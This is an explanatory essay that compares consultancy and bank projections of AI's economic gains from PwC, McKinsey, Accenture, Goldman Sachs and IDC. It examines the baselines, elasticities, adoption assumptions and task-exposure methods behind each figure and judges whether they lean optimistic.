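# Are consultancy projections of AI's economic gains too optimistic?

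## What the projections claim and what "too optimistic" would mean

Since 2016, consulting firms, investment banks and market researchers have published estimates of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to the world economy. The best-known run to several trillion dollars a year by 2030 or 2035. Most of the headline figures are the difference between two scenarios, one in which businesses and consumers adopt AI widely and one in which the economy carries on as before. Some economists think these estimates are several times too high. Others think they are defensible but that readers mistake them for forecasts, and a smaller group expects AI to add far more than the consultancies have projected.

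### The headline figures

The consulting firm Accenture made an early and unusually large projection. Its *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Double Annual Economic Growth Rate* (2016) projected that AI could double the growth rates of 12 developed economies by 2035. US growth would rise from 2.6% to 4.6% a year, making the economy $8.3 trillion larger in 2035 than it would otherwise be. Accenture's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Increase Corporate Profitability in 16 Industries* (2017) extended the analysis and put the total gain across 12 economies at $14 trillion.

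The $15.7 trillion figure for 2030 comes from *Sizing the prize*, a June 2017 report by the accounting and consulting firm PwC. A year later, the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, estimated about $13 trillion by 2030 in *Notes from the AI frontier*.

The projections above all predate ChatGPT. In March 2023, four months after its release, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, could eventually raise annual world output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* later that year estimated a gain of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion annually. *Artificial Intelligence Will Contribute $19.9 Trillion to the Global Economy through 2030* (2024), from the market-research firm IDC, gave a cumulative total, which IDC (2025)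 raised to $22.3 trillion seven months later. PwC's *AI can potentially boost global GDP by up to 15 percentage points* (2025) changed the firm's headline figure from a dollar amount to a percentage, for 2035.

The dollar amounts measure different things. PwC's $15.7 trillion is the extra output of one year, 2030, in 2016 prices. IDC's $19.9 trillion is a total over several years, and its figure for 2030 alone is $4.9 trillion, according to Axios' *AI will add $19.9 trillion to global economy by 2030, IDC predicts* (2024). IDC also counts AI companies' revenue and spending on AI infrastructure, so a dollar that a firm spends on a data centre enters the total in full, even if the firm would otherwise have spent it on a warehouse. IDC's number is therefore a gross total of AI-related activity and a poor guide to how much AI would enlarge the economy.

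### Levels and growth rates

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services produced in an economy in a year. Accenture uses gross value added, a close approximation. GDP rises when people work more hours or when output per hour, called labour productivity, increases. Labour productivity can rise because workers have more machines or because firms make better use of the workers and machines they already have. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures only the second effect. When firms buy a lot of new equipment, as they do for AI, labour productivity can rise faster than TFP.

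A gain can also be a higher level of output or faster growth, and confusing the two produces very large errors. Suppose an economy would grow 3% a year without AI, and AI makes it 7% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. Growth averages about 3.7% over that decade. If growth then returns to 3%, the economy stays 7% larger than it would have been without AI. If AI instead adds 0.7 points to growth permanently, the economy is about 22% larger after thirty years.

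PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018), the technical report behind the $15.7 trillion figure, explicitly projects faster growth only between 2017 and 2030 and makes no claim that AI changes the world economy's long-run growth rate. Accenture's 2016 claim is bolder because Purdy and Daugherty's *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*, the full report behind the press release, treats the higher growth rate as a steady state and calculates how much sooner each economy would double in size. An economy takes 27 years to double at 2.6% annual growth and 15 years at 4.6%.

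The table below converts the headline projections to percentage points of extra growth a year. Where a publisher gives only a higher level by a target date, the last column shows the constant yearly addition that would produce it. For example, PwC's 14% over 13 years works out to 1.0% a year, since 1.01^13 ≈ 1.14.

| Projection | Headline | Arithmetic | Extra growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
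| Accenture, 2016 (US only) | 4.6% growth instead of 2.6% by 2035 | 4.6 − 2.6; or a 35% higher level over 19 years | 2.0 by 2035; 1.6 on average |
| Accenture, 2017 (16 industries, 12 economies) | $14 trillion by 2035 | Accenture's own weighted average | 1.7 |
| PwC, 2017 | $15.7 trillion, up to 14%, by 2030 | 14% over 13 years | 1.0 |
| McKinsey Global Institute, 2018 | $13 trillion, about 16%, by 2030 | 16% over 12 years | 1.2 |
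| Hatzius and colleagues, 2023 | 7% of world GDP | 7% over 10 years | 0.7 |
| McKinsey, 2023 | $2.6–4.4 trillion a year | 2.5–4.2% once, here spread over 17 years to 2040 | 0.1–0.2 |
| IDC, 2024 | $19.9 trillion, cumulative, through 2030 | From about 1.1% to 3.5% of world GDP in 6 years | 0.4, if none of the spending displaced other spending |
| PwC, 2025 | Up to 15 percentage points by 2035 | PwC's own conversion | About 1.0 |

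PwC's 2018 baseline has the world economy growing 3.0% a year, from $75 trillion in 2016 to $114 trillion in 2030. The AI gain would lift that to about 4%. PwC compares the extra percentage point of annual growth with the one that began with nineteenth-century industrialisation.

The McKinsey Global Institute and PwC percentages use different baselines. McKinsey expressed its 16% relative to "today", and $13 trillion is 16% of about $81 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy at the time. Against PwC's $114 trillion baseline for 2030, $13 trillion would be 11%, or 0.9 points a year. On that baseline PwC's projection is larger than McKinsey's, although its headline percentage is smaller.

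Goldman's economists also published a larger figure, a gain of about 1.5 percentage points a year in US labour productivity growth and 1.4 points worldwide. Ten years of 1.4 points would leave productivity about 15% higher, twice the 7% they give for world GDP. They go from one figure to the other in a single sentence without showing how. Readers may therefore need to check which figure a citation of Goldman refers to.

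PwC's conversion of its 2025 figure is lower than the 1.4 or 1.5 points a year that 15 points in a decade would suggest, probably because its methodology document, *Value in motion*, expresses results as growth relative to 2023. Fifteen points of 2023 output are a smaller share of the larger economy of 2035. If that economy had grown 30% without AI, for instance, the gain would be 15 on top of 130, or 11.5%, which is 0.9 points a year over twelve years. The 15 points are also the highest of PwC's three scenarios; the other two give 8% and 1%.

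McKinsey's 2023 range is the easiest to misread, because of the word "annually". It means that once firms everywhere used the 63 applications McKinsey studied, the world would produce $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion more each year than it would without them. The gain would not grow by that amount each year. *Economic Forecast*, a news item from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, correctly describes it as roughly 2 to 4% of one year's world GDP.

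Pham and Le (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Environment through Technical Change*, mistook McKinsey's estimate of AI's total effect on production for a yearly growth rate. They needed the estimate to study whether AI could help avert an environmental disaster. They correctly divided the middle of McKinsey's range, $3.5 trillion, by 2023 world GDP of $105.44 trillion to get 3.32%, but then multiplied this by ten to get 33.2% over a decade. That would mean the world producing about $35 trillion more in the tenth year, instead of McKinsey's $3.5 trillion. As a result, they list McKinsey as far more optimistic than Goldman, whose 7% they correctly read as a ten-year total, although McKinsey's 3.3% is less than half of Goldman's figure.

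McKinsey did publish a yearly figure for generative AI alone, a projected gain of 0.1 to 0.6% in labour productivity through 2040. Pictet Asset Management's *Surveying forecasts of AI's economic effects* instead lists 0.5% and 3.4% in the McKinsey row of its comparison table, which are McKinsey's figures for generative AI combined with all other automation technologies.

### The baseline and the AI increment

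Each of these projections except IDC's has two parts, a baseline and an AI increment. The baseline is the path the modellers assume the economy would take without the AI gains they are estimating. The increment is the difference between the projected economy and that baseline, and the headline figure is the increment alone.

Suppose a trade war shrinks PwC's baseline for 2030 from $114 trillion to $108 trillion, and AI still adds just under 14%. World GDP would then be about $123 trillion, not the $130 trillion that the original projection implied. Someone who compared only the totals would conclude that AI had disappointed, although it had added the same share of output and nearly as many dollars ($14.9 trillion instead of $15.7 trillion). PwC said in 2018 that it was estimating the effect of AI alone, with everything else as expected, and it listed shifts in trade policy, financial busts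 and geopolitical shocks among the forces that could mask that effect. The trade war would make PwC's estimate of AI's contribution wrong only if it changed how widely or how well firms use AI, for example by cutting some countries off from advanced chips. Likewise, world GDP of $130 trillion in 2030 would not show that PwC was right if something other than AI had caused the boom.

Readers can still misjudge a projected gain if they don't know its baseline. PwC built its 2018 baseline from historical rates of technological change, which already include whatever earlier AI had contributed, and it conceded that it could not say exactly how much of its AI gain was additional. For the 2025 report it started from a standard projection that already assumes gradual progress in AI, and cut baseline growth by a fifth to avoid counting that progress twice. If the standard projection were 3% a year,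 PwC's baseline would be 2.4%, and an extra percentage point from AI would bring growth to 3.4%. A reader who saw only the headline gain and added it to an ordinary 3% forecast would get 4%, which overstates PwC's projection.

PwC then lowered the baseline again, by 6.8% of GDP, for the physical damage from climate change, using a figure from a paper that *Nature* later retracted. PwC responded that any revision would leave the relative size of its three scenarios unchanged, because the adjustment applies to their shared baseline. That is correct for the AI increment, but a revision would still change the projected size of the economy in 2035.

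### When a projection is too optimistic

A projection is a number computed from stated assumptions, and it is a forecast only if its author expects those assumptions to hold. Several of the headline figures are weaker still. They are estimates of potential, meaning the gain if people used the technology wherever it could be profitable, with no prediction of when they will. McKinsey Global Institute called its 2018 analysis a guide to potential impact. Hatzius and colleagues wrote that the uncertainty was too great for them to include their findings in Goldman Sachs' baseline economic forecasts. The bank's public summary, *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, omits that sentence.

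Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* forecasts that AI will add 0.4 percentage points to US GDP growth by 2034, with an average of 0.3 in other developed economies and 0.2 in the more advanced emerging ones. The bank's earlier estimate of AI's potential in the US was larger, at 1.5 points, but it was for labour productivity growth, not GDP growth. A shortfall against the 0.4 would be a forecasting error, while a shortfall against the 1.5 might only mean that firms were slow to adopt AI.

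One missed projection is little evidence against the rest, because any estimate for 2035 will be off by some amount. Systematic optimism is the stronger charge that projections are too high on average. Showing it takes many independent projections, and the AI headlines supply fewer than they seem to. Accenture took its estimates of which tasks machines could do from a 2013 study of US occupations by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. Pictet Asset Management notes that most forecasters draw on a single database of American jobs, O*NET. If that data overstates what AI can do, every forecast that relies on it shares the error, so agreement at around one point a year is weaker confirmation than agreement among five separate studies would be.

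There are three ways to test whether the projections lean too optimistic. The most direct is to compare past projections with what happened. For AI this is only partly possible in 2026, since the target dates are 2030 and 2035 and nobody can observe the economy that would have existed without AI. McKinsey Global Institute also expected a slow start, with a contribution to growth three or more times higher by 2030 than in the first five years, and warned against treating slow early growth as proof that AI's effect will be limited. That may well be right, but it also means that most early evidence can't count against the projection. Projections for older technologies offer a more complete record because their target dates have passed.

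Another test compares current projections with estimates from economists who have no AI services to sell. Pictet's table gives 0.07% a year for the US from Daron Acemoglu of MIT and 0.68% from Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same method with different inputs. This nearly tenfold gap shows that an independent estimate isn't necessarily correct. The comparison would count against the consultancies if their figures, converted to the same unit, were consistently at or above the top of the academic range.

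Readers can also check a projection for assumptions that can only raise the result. Accenture's is the clearest example. Purdy and Daugherty estimated US output in 2035 under three scenarios. Without AI, output is $23.8 trillion. If AI raises TFP, as economists have usually assumed new technologies do, it adds $0.9 trillion, or about 0.2 points of growth a year. If AI counts as a new factor of production alongside labour and capital, it adds a further $7.4 trillion. Nearly nine-tenths of the $8.3 trillion headline gain therefore depends on one modelling choice that could not have lowered the total. They also assumed constant employment in the long run, which rules out any loss of output from people who never find new work. However, they assumed that AI would reach only half of its technical potential by 2035, which lowers the estimate.

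Likewise, leaving out a cost, such as the pollution from power plants that supply data centres, can only make a projection of net gains too high. A fair test must also count omissions that make projections too low. McKinsey valued generative AI at its 2023 capabilities, which later models have far surpassed, and leaving out those improvements can only have made its estimate too low.

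## How PwC and McKinsey reached $15.7 trillion and $13 trillion

When PwC and the McKinsey Global Institute made their projections, no country published figures on how much AI its companies used, so both firms had to use substitutes they could measure. PwC used past investment in computers and machinery, plus its own experts' ratings of possible AI products. The McKinsey Global Institute relied mainly on surveys of companies. Both results depend heavily on how well these substitutes represent AI.

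PwC's $15.7 trillion projection combines $6.6 trillion from higher productivity, or 5.8% of the world's GDP in 2030, with $9.1 trillion from better products, or 8%. PwC estimated the two effects separately and fed both into a model of the world economy.

### Computers and machinery as a stand-in for AI

For the productivity part, PwC took the stock of software, databases, computer hardware and machinery between 1997 and 2015 and treated it as if it were AI. It then ran a regression, a statistical method for estimating how much one quantity changes with another while holding other factors constant. In simplified form, the equation was:

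growth in output per hour = β × growth in AI-type capital per worker + other factors

The remaining factors were other kinds of capital, research spending, the share of workers with a degree, and each industry's own long-run trend. The number β is an elasticity, the percentage change in productivity that goes with a 1% change in AI-type capital per worker. PwC's elasticity for North America is 0.51, so 1% more of this capital per worker raises output per hour by 0.51%.

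Suppose a company has 100 workers and $1 million of software and machines, or $10,000 per worker. It automates 20 jobs and spends some of the saved wages on AI, which brings the total to $1.2 million. The remaining 80 workers now have $15,000 of software and machines each, 50% more than before. At an elasticity of 0.51, their output per hour rises by about 23%, since 1.5^0.51 ≈ 1.23.

PwC did a similar calculation for each region and sector. It took the number of jobs lost from an earlier PwC study and assumed that every occupation with at least a 70% probability of automation by 2030 would disappear. It also assumed that the share of wage savings firms invested in AI would match AI's existing share of their capital spending. It then added the long-run growth in AI-type capital that was unrelated to replacing workers.

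This method measures AI's effect only if AI raises productivity about as much as computers and machinery did, a condition PwC itself stated. AI could be better or worse than a typical machine bought in 2005, so the proxy doesn't obviously bias the estimate in either direction. The size of the elasticities is a bigger worry.

PwC started from a standard formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which the elasticity for capital equals the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. That share is around 40% in the United States, so 1% more of *every* kind of capital per worker should raise output per worker by about 0.4%. PwC estimated that 1% more of just software, computers and machinery per worker would raise output per worker by 0.51% in North America and 0.94% in China.

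Elasticities this high could be right if one firm's investment in technology also helped other firms. But they could also reflect reverse causation, because an industry with booming sales tends to get more output from each worker and to buy more equipment in the same year. PwC removed each industry's long-run trend, and its results barely changed when it allowed for shocks that hit all industries at once, but neither step accounts for a boom in a single industry.

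China accounts for $7.0 trillion of PwC's $15.7 trillion. PwC attributed the high Chinese elasticity to catching up from a low starting point. But the same national regression found that 1% more of other capital went with 0.94% lower productivity. Firms usually buy both kinds of capital together, and if they increased both by the same percentage, the two effects would cancel out. A likelier explanation for the high elasticity is that the regression couldn't separate the effects of the two. The Chinese equation also failed PwC's test of whether it had the right form, which PwC judged "not overly problematic" because its models were only approximations.

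The North American elasticity of 0.51 is hard to trace. PwC's first regression, on data ending in 2007, gave 0.35. PwC then ran a second regression on other US data through 2015 and wrote that it had raised every sector's elasticity by the difference between the two national results. Every sector should therefore have risen by the same amount, but technology went from 0.65 to 0.69, while transport and logistics went from about −0.25, going by the coefficients in the appendix, to 0.53. If the productivity gain is proportional to the elasticity, using 0.35 instead of 0.51 would take about $0.5 trillion off the total. For South Korea, the main table has a lower figure than the appendix, 0.50 against 0.83.

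### Insignificant and negative estimates

PwC used its estimates even when they were not statistically significant, meaning the data could not rule out an effect of zero. Seven of its 35 sector estimates are positive but not significant. One of these is the estimate of 0.44 for manufacturing and construction in China, the sector with the largest dollar gain in the projection, at $2.5 trillion.

PwC argued that a statistically insignificant estimate is still the best one available. That is reasonable as long as some estimates can be too high and others too low. But PwC also replaced negative estimates with zero, on the grounds that automation can't plausibly make workers less productive. Suppose that AI-type capital had no effect in two sectors, and that chance produced estimates of +0.1 and −0.1. These average zero, but PwC's correction raises the average to +0.05, even though the true effect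 is zero.

Together, the two rules can only raise the total, compared with counting every insignificant estimate as zero. The zero floor made little difference by itself, because only two estimates were negative, at −0.05 and −0.06. The seven positive insignificant estimates matter more, and include one of the largest elasticities in North America, 0.73 for health, education and other services.

### From 300 uses of AI to $9.1 trillion

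PwC had thinner evidence for the larger part of its projection, the gain from better products. It worked with Fraunhofer, a European research organisation, to collect nearly 300 possible uses of AI. They rated each from 1 to 5 on how far it would personalise a product, improve its quality and save customers time. Products that could affect life and death, such as a car that avoids accidents, scored 5 on quality. PwC then averaged the scores within each sector. Health, education and other services scored highest on personalisation, at 4.3.

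The researchers had deliberately chosen the most attractive uses of AI, including some that nobody had yet put into practice. A sector's average score therefore describes its most promising products, but PwC applied it to the whole sector.

PwC made further assumptions to turn the scores into economic quantities. For personalisation, it used a survey by Deloitte, another consultancy, in which consumers said they would pay 25% more on average for a personalised product. The survey covered 15 product lines, such as clothing, holidays and soft drinks, and PwC extended its results to sectors as different as mining and healthcare. A sector with a score of 5 would have received the full premium, and one with a score of 1 received nothing. Consumers may also pay less in a shop than they say they would in a survey.

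PwC found too little published research to estimate AI's effect on quality, so it asked its own UK economists for the lowest effect that could reasonably go with each score. This was a cautious choice, but the estimates are still the opinions of one firm's staff. Time savings hardly affected the result.

Most of the $9.1 trillion comes from lower prices, not from people valuing better goods more highly. In PwC's model, better goods raise profits, and higher profits attract new firms. Competition then pushes prices down, so people can buy more with the same income. This works only if new firms can enter markets as easily as they could in 2017. PwC acknowledged that they might not be able to if a few companies kept almost exclusive control of the data.

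### The adoption curve and the world model

PwC had now estimated the total effect for each sector and region, but not its timing. To estimate the timing, it assumed that adoption follows an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. It averaged this curve with a straight line to make the start and end less abrupt. It then slowed adoption in regions with low scores on the Global Innovation Index, an international ranking of countries' capacity to innovate. A region scoring 77% as high as the top country, for example, would take 30% longer to reach the same level of adoption.

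In PwC's main scenario, adoption picks up around 2021 or 2022, and North America's productivity gain peaks around 2025. If PwC was right, most of that gain has already happened, although other factors may be obscuring it.

PwC fed the results into a computable general equilibrium model, a large set of equations describing households, firms and governments. Prices and wages in the model adjust until supply matches demand in every market at once. Economists have long used such models to study trade agreements and carbon taxes. PwC's version had seven regions and seven sectors.

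The advantage of such a model is that it can't count the same gain twice, because every dollar that someone spends is a dollar that someone else earns. Its weakness is that it needs assumptions about how people and firms respond, such as how readily a firm replaces workers with machines when machines get cheaper. PwC chose these assumptions to fit the world economy as a whole and didn't adjust them for individual countries. It also noted that researchers have checked very few models of this kind against historical experience.

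The table shows the elasticities and the gains by region. To estimate each elasticity, PwC used a single country to represent the whole region.

| Region | Country in the regression | Elasticity | Gain in 2030, % of GDP | Part from productivity, points | Gain, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | China | 0.94 | 26.1 | 13.3 | 7.0 |
| North America | United States | 0.51 | 14.5 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
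| Northern Europe | United Kingdom | 0.21 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Developed Asia | South Korea | 0.50 | 10.4 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Southern Europe | Spain | 0.20 | 11.5 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Latin America | Argentina | 0.10 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Rest of the world | None | None | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Some of the stand-ins are weak. The Argentine regression had only 12 observations. PwC also had no data on which jobs in China machines could do, so it used data from South Korea.

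India is in the last row, along with Africa, Australia, Russia and much of the Middle East. PwC lacked data for these countries and assumed that none of them would adopt AI, which it gave as one reason why its total might be too low. India alone makes that a serious omission. But the model still gives this group $1.2 trillion, purely from trading with countries that use AI. As a share of GDP, that is slightly more than Latin America gains, even though Latin America adopts AI in the model. This suggests that the model exaggerates the gains from trade.

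### The tests behind the $11.2 trillion

PwC reran its model with three changes, one at a time:

| Scenario | What changed | Gain in 2030 | % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Nothing | $15.7 trillion | 13.8 |
| Lower product quality | AI improves quality 35% less | $15.2 trillion | 13.3 |
| Delayed revolution | Adoption starts later and then rises faster | $14.2 trillion | 12.5 |
| Slow uptake | Regions reach their 2030 adoption levels in 2040 | $11.2 trillion | 9.8 |

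PwC described $11.2 trillion as the "minimum" impact across its scenarios, but this is the lowest result of four runs, not a lower bound on AI's effect. Two of the three tests concern only when firms adopt AI, and none changes the elasticities, the number of jobs that AI replaces or the ratings of the 300 uses. PwC considered these the more robust part of the work, so it instead tested the steps that turned them into inputs for the model.

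In the slow-uptake scenario, productivity supplies 4.4% of GDP, or about $5 trillion. If the true elasticities were half as large as those PwC used and the productivity gain fell in proportion, the total would drop to about $8.7 trillion, well below PwC's minimum. Halving the elasticities is not an extreme test, because they far exceed what the standard formula implies.

The projection also holds everything else equal, including commodity prices, trade policy and geopolitics. PwC therefore told readers to treat its results as the potential "size of the economic prize".

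### McKinsey's survey and its seven channels

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, published McKinsey's full paper as *Assessing the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). McKinsey criticised earlier research for estimating AI's gross potential without subtracting the cost of introducing it, and set out to include those costs.

McKinsey started with how quickly companies take up AI. Its main evidence was a June 2017 survey of about 3,000 companies in 14 sectors, combined with its annual survey on digital technology. It looked at five kinds of AI: computer vision, natural language, virtual assistants, machine learning, and software that automates routine office processes. McKinsey counted a company as "adopting" AI if it invested in at least one, even if only for a pilot, and as "fully absorbing" AI if it used all five throughout its operations.

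In McKinsey's average simulation, 70% of companies adopt AI by 2030, up from 33% at the time of the study. About 35% fully absorb it, up from 3%. These percentages weight companies by their share of economic activity. McKinsey also counted partial use, which brings total absorption to about 50%.

McKinsey combined these adoption rates with two of its own databases, one covering about 2,000 work activities and how far machines could perform them, and the other covering about 400 business uses of AI. It then calculated the effect of AI through seven channels. The table splits one of them, innovation, into the gains of innovating firms and the losses of their competitors. All figures are percentages of world GDP at the time of the study.

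| Channel | Effect by 2030, % |
|---|---|
| Augmentation: more investment and workers to build and run AI | +3 |
| Substitution: machines take over work from people | +11 |
| New and better products and services | +24 |
| Sales that competitors lose to those products | −17 |
| Cross-border data flows | +2 |
| Reinvestment of the extra income | +3 |
| **Gross effect** | **26** |
| Transition and implementation costs | −5 |
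| Harm to workers and lost spending | −4 |
| **Net effect** | **16** |

The rows would give a net effect of 17, but McKinsey rounded each figure separately.

McKinsey estimates that substitution is worth about $9 trillion. It assumes that displaced workers can find other work, because output grows only if they go on producing something. In its simulation, machines take over roughly 17 or 18% of working hours by 2030, two or three percentage points more than in its earlier research, which did not explicitly model how competition speeds up adoption.

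The innovation figures are much less certain, because the net gain of 7% is a small difference between two large numbers, the gains from new products and the losses to rivals. Uber's fares, for instance, partly replaced fares that taxi drivers would have earned. McKinsey assumed that about 70% of the gain from new products comes at rivals' expense, based on its own surveys and what it called anecdotal evidence. If the true share were 80%, the total would fall by about $2 trillion, and at 60% it would rise by about as much. Nobody had good enough evidence in 2018 to choose between those figures.

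The two largest deductions after that, for transition costs and harm to workers, together remove about a third of the gross gain. They include severance pay, retraining, consultants' fees and reduced spending by unemployed people. PwC's calculation has no separate deduction for severance, retraining or consultants. McKinsey was also fairly cautious about workers, assuming that the cost of supporting a displaced worker might last six months, while much of the literature assumes one month.

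One weakness of McKinsey's method relative to PwC's is that it adds the channels together without a model to keep them consistent. The same dollar of extra income might be counted as both a productivity gain and reinvestment, and some costs might be another firm's revenue. In the ITU paper, McKinsey conceded that its cost items might not simply add up and that the question needed a fuller macroeconomic simulation.

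### An average result and an upper bound

McKinsey expects most of the 16% gain to come after 2023. According to *AI could yield major boost to early adopters over competitors*, an article on the trade site Consultancy.uk, the figure for 2030 is 15 points higher than the one McKinsey expected for 2023, which leaves a net gain of about 1% by 2023. McKinsey's simulation therefore adds about 0.2% of 2018 output a year for the first five years and about 2% a year for the next seven, so the average of 1.2% a year doesn't describe either period. Evidence against the projection can only come from the years after 2023.

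Even the average would be unusually large by historical standards. McKinsey cited estimates that steam engines raised productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points a year between 1850 and 1910, and that information technology raised it by 0.6 points a year in the 2000s. The projection implies that AI will add about twice as much to annual growth as information technology did, though McKinsey warned that the comparison is only rough because the AI figure covers a whole family of technologies.

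McKinsey's warnings in the ITU paper were stronger than the headline suggests. It wrote that its figures "should not be read as exact forecasts" and that the main purpose was to show how one might simulate AI's effects. More importantly, it told readers to treat the result as an upper bound, because early adopters may have been overrepresented in the surveys and later ones might adopt AI more slowly. The simulation is highly sensitive to the survey answers because the adoption rates feed into substitution, innovation and transition costs.

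The $13 trillion is therefore both the average of McKinsey's simulations and, by the firm's own account, the most readers should expect. Both descriptions can be true because averaging many runs doesn't correct the skew in the survey they all start from. But a reader who sees only the first will think the true figure is as likely to be higher as lower. The McKinsey Global Institute's web summary describes the simulation as an average and doesn't mention that the figure is an upper bound.

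Other choices lowered the estimates. McKinsey left out some of the consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, such as saved time or better health. It also noted that competition could speed up adoption if agile new companies entered the market sooner than expected. Neither firm tried to value AI technologies that nobody had conceived of in 2017 or 2018.

### How much the two totals confirm each other

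Wladawsky-Berger (2018) noted that PwC and McKinsey reached fairly similar growth estimates using different data and methods. Normally, this agreement would be a good reason to trust both.

The two totals are close partly because differences of several trillion dollars between their components offset each other. McKinsey estimates $9 trillion from machines replacing workers, while PwC estimates $6.6 trillion from all productivity gains combined. For new and better products, McKinsey estimates $6 trillion and PwC $9.1 trillion. McKinsey then subtracts about $7 trillion in costs, and PwC makes no equivalent deduction. If PwC had subtracted the same costs, its total would have been closer to $9 trillion.

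PwC's and McKinsey's methods overlap, so their estimates are only partly independent. PwC's job automation study drew partly on the Frey and Osborne ratings that Accenture also used, and PwC noted that McKinsey had used O*NET, the database behind those ratings. PwC and McKinsey also both assumed S-shaped adoption.

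## How the generative AI projections were built

The substitute measures that PwC and the McKinsey Global Institute used in 2017 and 2018 covered older kinds of AI, such as software that recognises images or automates office processes. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, hardly any company had experience with software that could draft a contract or write code on request. Forecasters had no investment record or survey answers to extrapolate from, so they turned to lists of what people do at work. The O*NET database lists the activities in each American occupation, and a forecaster can judge which ones a language model could do. Economists use the term "task exposure" for the share of work that AI could do or speed up.

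Consultancies had used such ratings before, for instance to estimate how many jobs would disappear, but now the ratings became the starting point for the whole calculation. Their main advantage is that they need no history of AI use. But they cover only what AI *could* do, so a forecaster still has to make separate assumptions about how many people lose their jobs, how much more everyone else produces and how soon firms start using the technology.

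### Goldman Sachs: from tasks to 1.5 points a year

In March 2023, Hatzius and colleagues estimated a gain of about 1.5 percentage points a year, which would double US labour productivity growth from its recent average of 1.5%. The table shows their inputs and the source of each.

| Step | Value in the main estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Activities AI can do | 13 of O*NET's 39 | Judged, after a review of earlier studies |
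| Hardest task AI can do | Level 4 on a 7-level scale | Assumed |
| Share of US work exposed | 25% | Calculated from the two rows above |
| Workers displaced | 7% | Assumed cut-off, applied to the exposure data |
| Displaced workers who find new jobs | Most, in slightly less productive jobs | Assumed, citing history |
| Gain for exposed workers who stay | 2–3 points a year | Measured, but on AI from before ChatGPT |
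| Period over which the gain arrives | 10 years, once about half of firms use AI | Assumed, citing history |

O*NET bases its descriptions of jobs on surveys of workers, but Goldman decided which activities AI can do. Its limit on difficulty matters as much as its list of activities. Goldman assumed that AI could complete tax forms for a small business, which is a level 4 task, but could not rule on a complicated motion in court, which is level 6. It also excluded jobs that people do mainly outdoors or with their hands. By this count, AI could do 46% of office and administrative work but 4% of maintenance and repair. The worldwide figure is 18%, partly because Goldman assumed that AI would have no effect on farming in emerging economies.

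To turn task exposure into effects on workers, Hatzius and colleagues assumed that a job disappears if AI can do at least half of its work, which applies to 7% of US employment. They assumed that another 63% of workers, with 10–49% of their work exposed, would keep their jobs and become more productive, and that the other 30% would see no real change. They chose these cut-offs for illustration, and nothing in the data shows that firms would start eliminating jobs at 50% exposure rather than at 40% or 70%.

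They then assumed that most displaced workers find other work, citing research by the economist David Autor and co-authors showing that 60% of workers are in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. But they also cited a study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which technology has displaced workers faster than it has created new work for them since the 1980s. Displacement and re-employment together account for only about 0.3 points of the projected 1.5-point annual gain, which would still be 1.2 points if nobody lost their job.

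Most of the gain therefore comes from people who keep their jobs. Hatzius and colleagues estimated this gain from five studies of firms that had adopted AI, which found increases in annual productivity growth of 1.7 to 6.8 percentage points, with a median of 2.6. This is the only step based on measurements of AI in use. But the studies date from 2019 to 2022, so they cover earlier kinds of AI, and firms that adopt a new technology early may be growing faster than their competitors anyway. Hatzius and colleagues acknowledged that these results were hard to extrapolate to generative AI.

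A rough calculation suggests that the numbers are at least consistent. If 63% of workers gain 2 points a year, economy-wide productivity growth rises by about 1.3 points, close to Goldman's 1.2 without displacement. After ten years, each of those workers would produce about 22% more. If AI does a quarter of someone's work, that person could produce up to 33% more, since 1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33. So Goldman's estimate works if people spend about two-thirds of the time they save on equally valuable work. Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel, uses a single formula to get from tasks to TFP, according to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, whereas Goldman added up separate effects for different groups of workers.

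The timing comes from two earlier technologies, the electric motor and the personal computer. For both, productivity started to accelerate about 20 years after the invention, when roughly half of US businesses used the technology, and annual growth was around 1.5 percentage points higher for the next ten years. Hatzius and colleagues noted that their estimate for AI was about the same size. This similarity is weaker support than it looks, because there are only two cases and Goldman assumed that AI's gains would arrive over ten years, the same period over which it measured the earlier booms. Spreading the same gain over 20 years would halve the yearly figure.

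### What moves Goldman's estimate

Hatzius and colleagues published a range of 0.3 to 3.0 points around their main estimate. The widest swings come from how capable AI turns out to be:

| Scenario | Share of US work exposed | Extra productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Much less powerful AI (up to about level 2) | 14% | 0.3 |
| Slightly less powerful AI | 20% | 0.8 |
| Main estimate (up to level 4) | 25% | 1.5 |
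| Slightly more powerful AI | 26% | 2.4 |
| Much more powerful AI (up to about level 6) | 27% | 2.9 |

In the bottom two rows of the table, slightly more powerful AI exposes only one more percentage point of work, yet the productivity gain rises by more than half. Something besides exposure must be driving the higher estimates, perhaps an assumption that better AI makes each worker more productive, but the report doesn't explain the difference.

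The limit of level 4 was a judgement about AI in March 2023. Models have improved greatly since then, so the scenarios with more powerful AI deserve more weight now. The scenarios with slower adoption give smaller gains, of 0.7 points a year if adoption takes 20 years and 0.5 if it takes 30. All of these figures depend on widespread use of generative AI, and none has a start date.

### Goldman's much smaller forecast

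Seven months later, Goldman added AI to its economic forecasts, but the effect was far smaller. Anstey reported for Bloomberg in October 2023 that the bank expected AI to add 0.1 percentage points to US GDP growth in 2027 and 0.4 points in 2034, when the economy would grow by 2.3%. In the euro area, it expected the effect to start in 2028 and reach 0.3 points by 2034.

If AI's addition to US growth rises evenly between 2027 and 2034, the economy ends up about 2% larger than it would otherwise be. Adding 1.5 points to annual productivity growth for ten years would raise output per hour by 16%.

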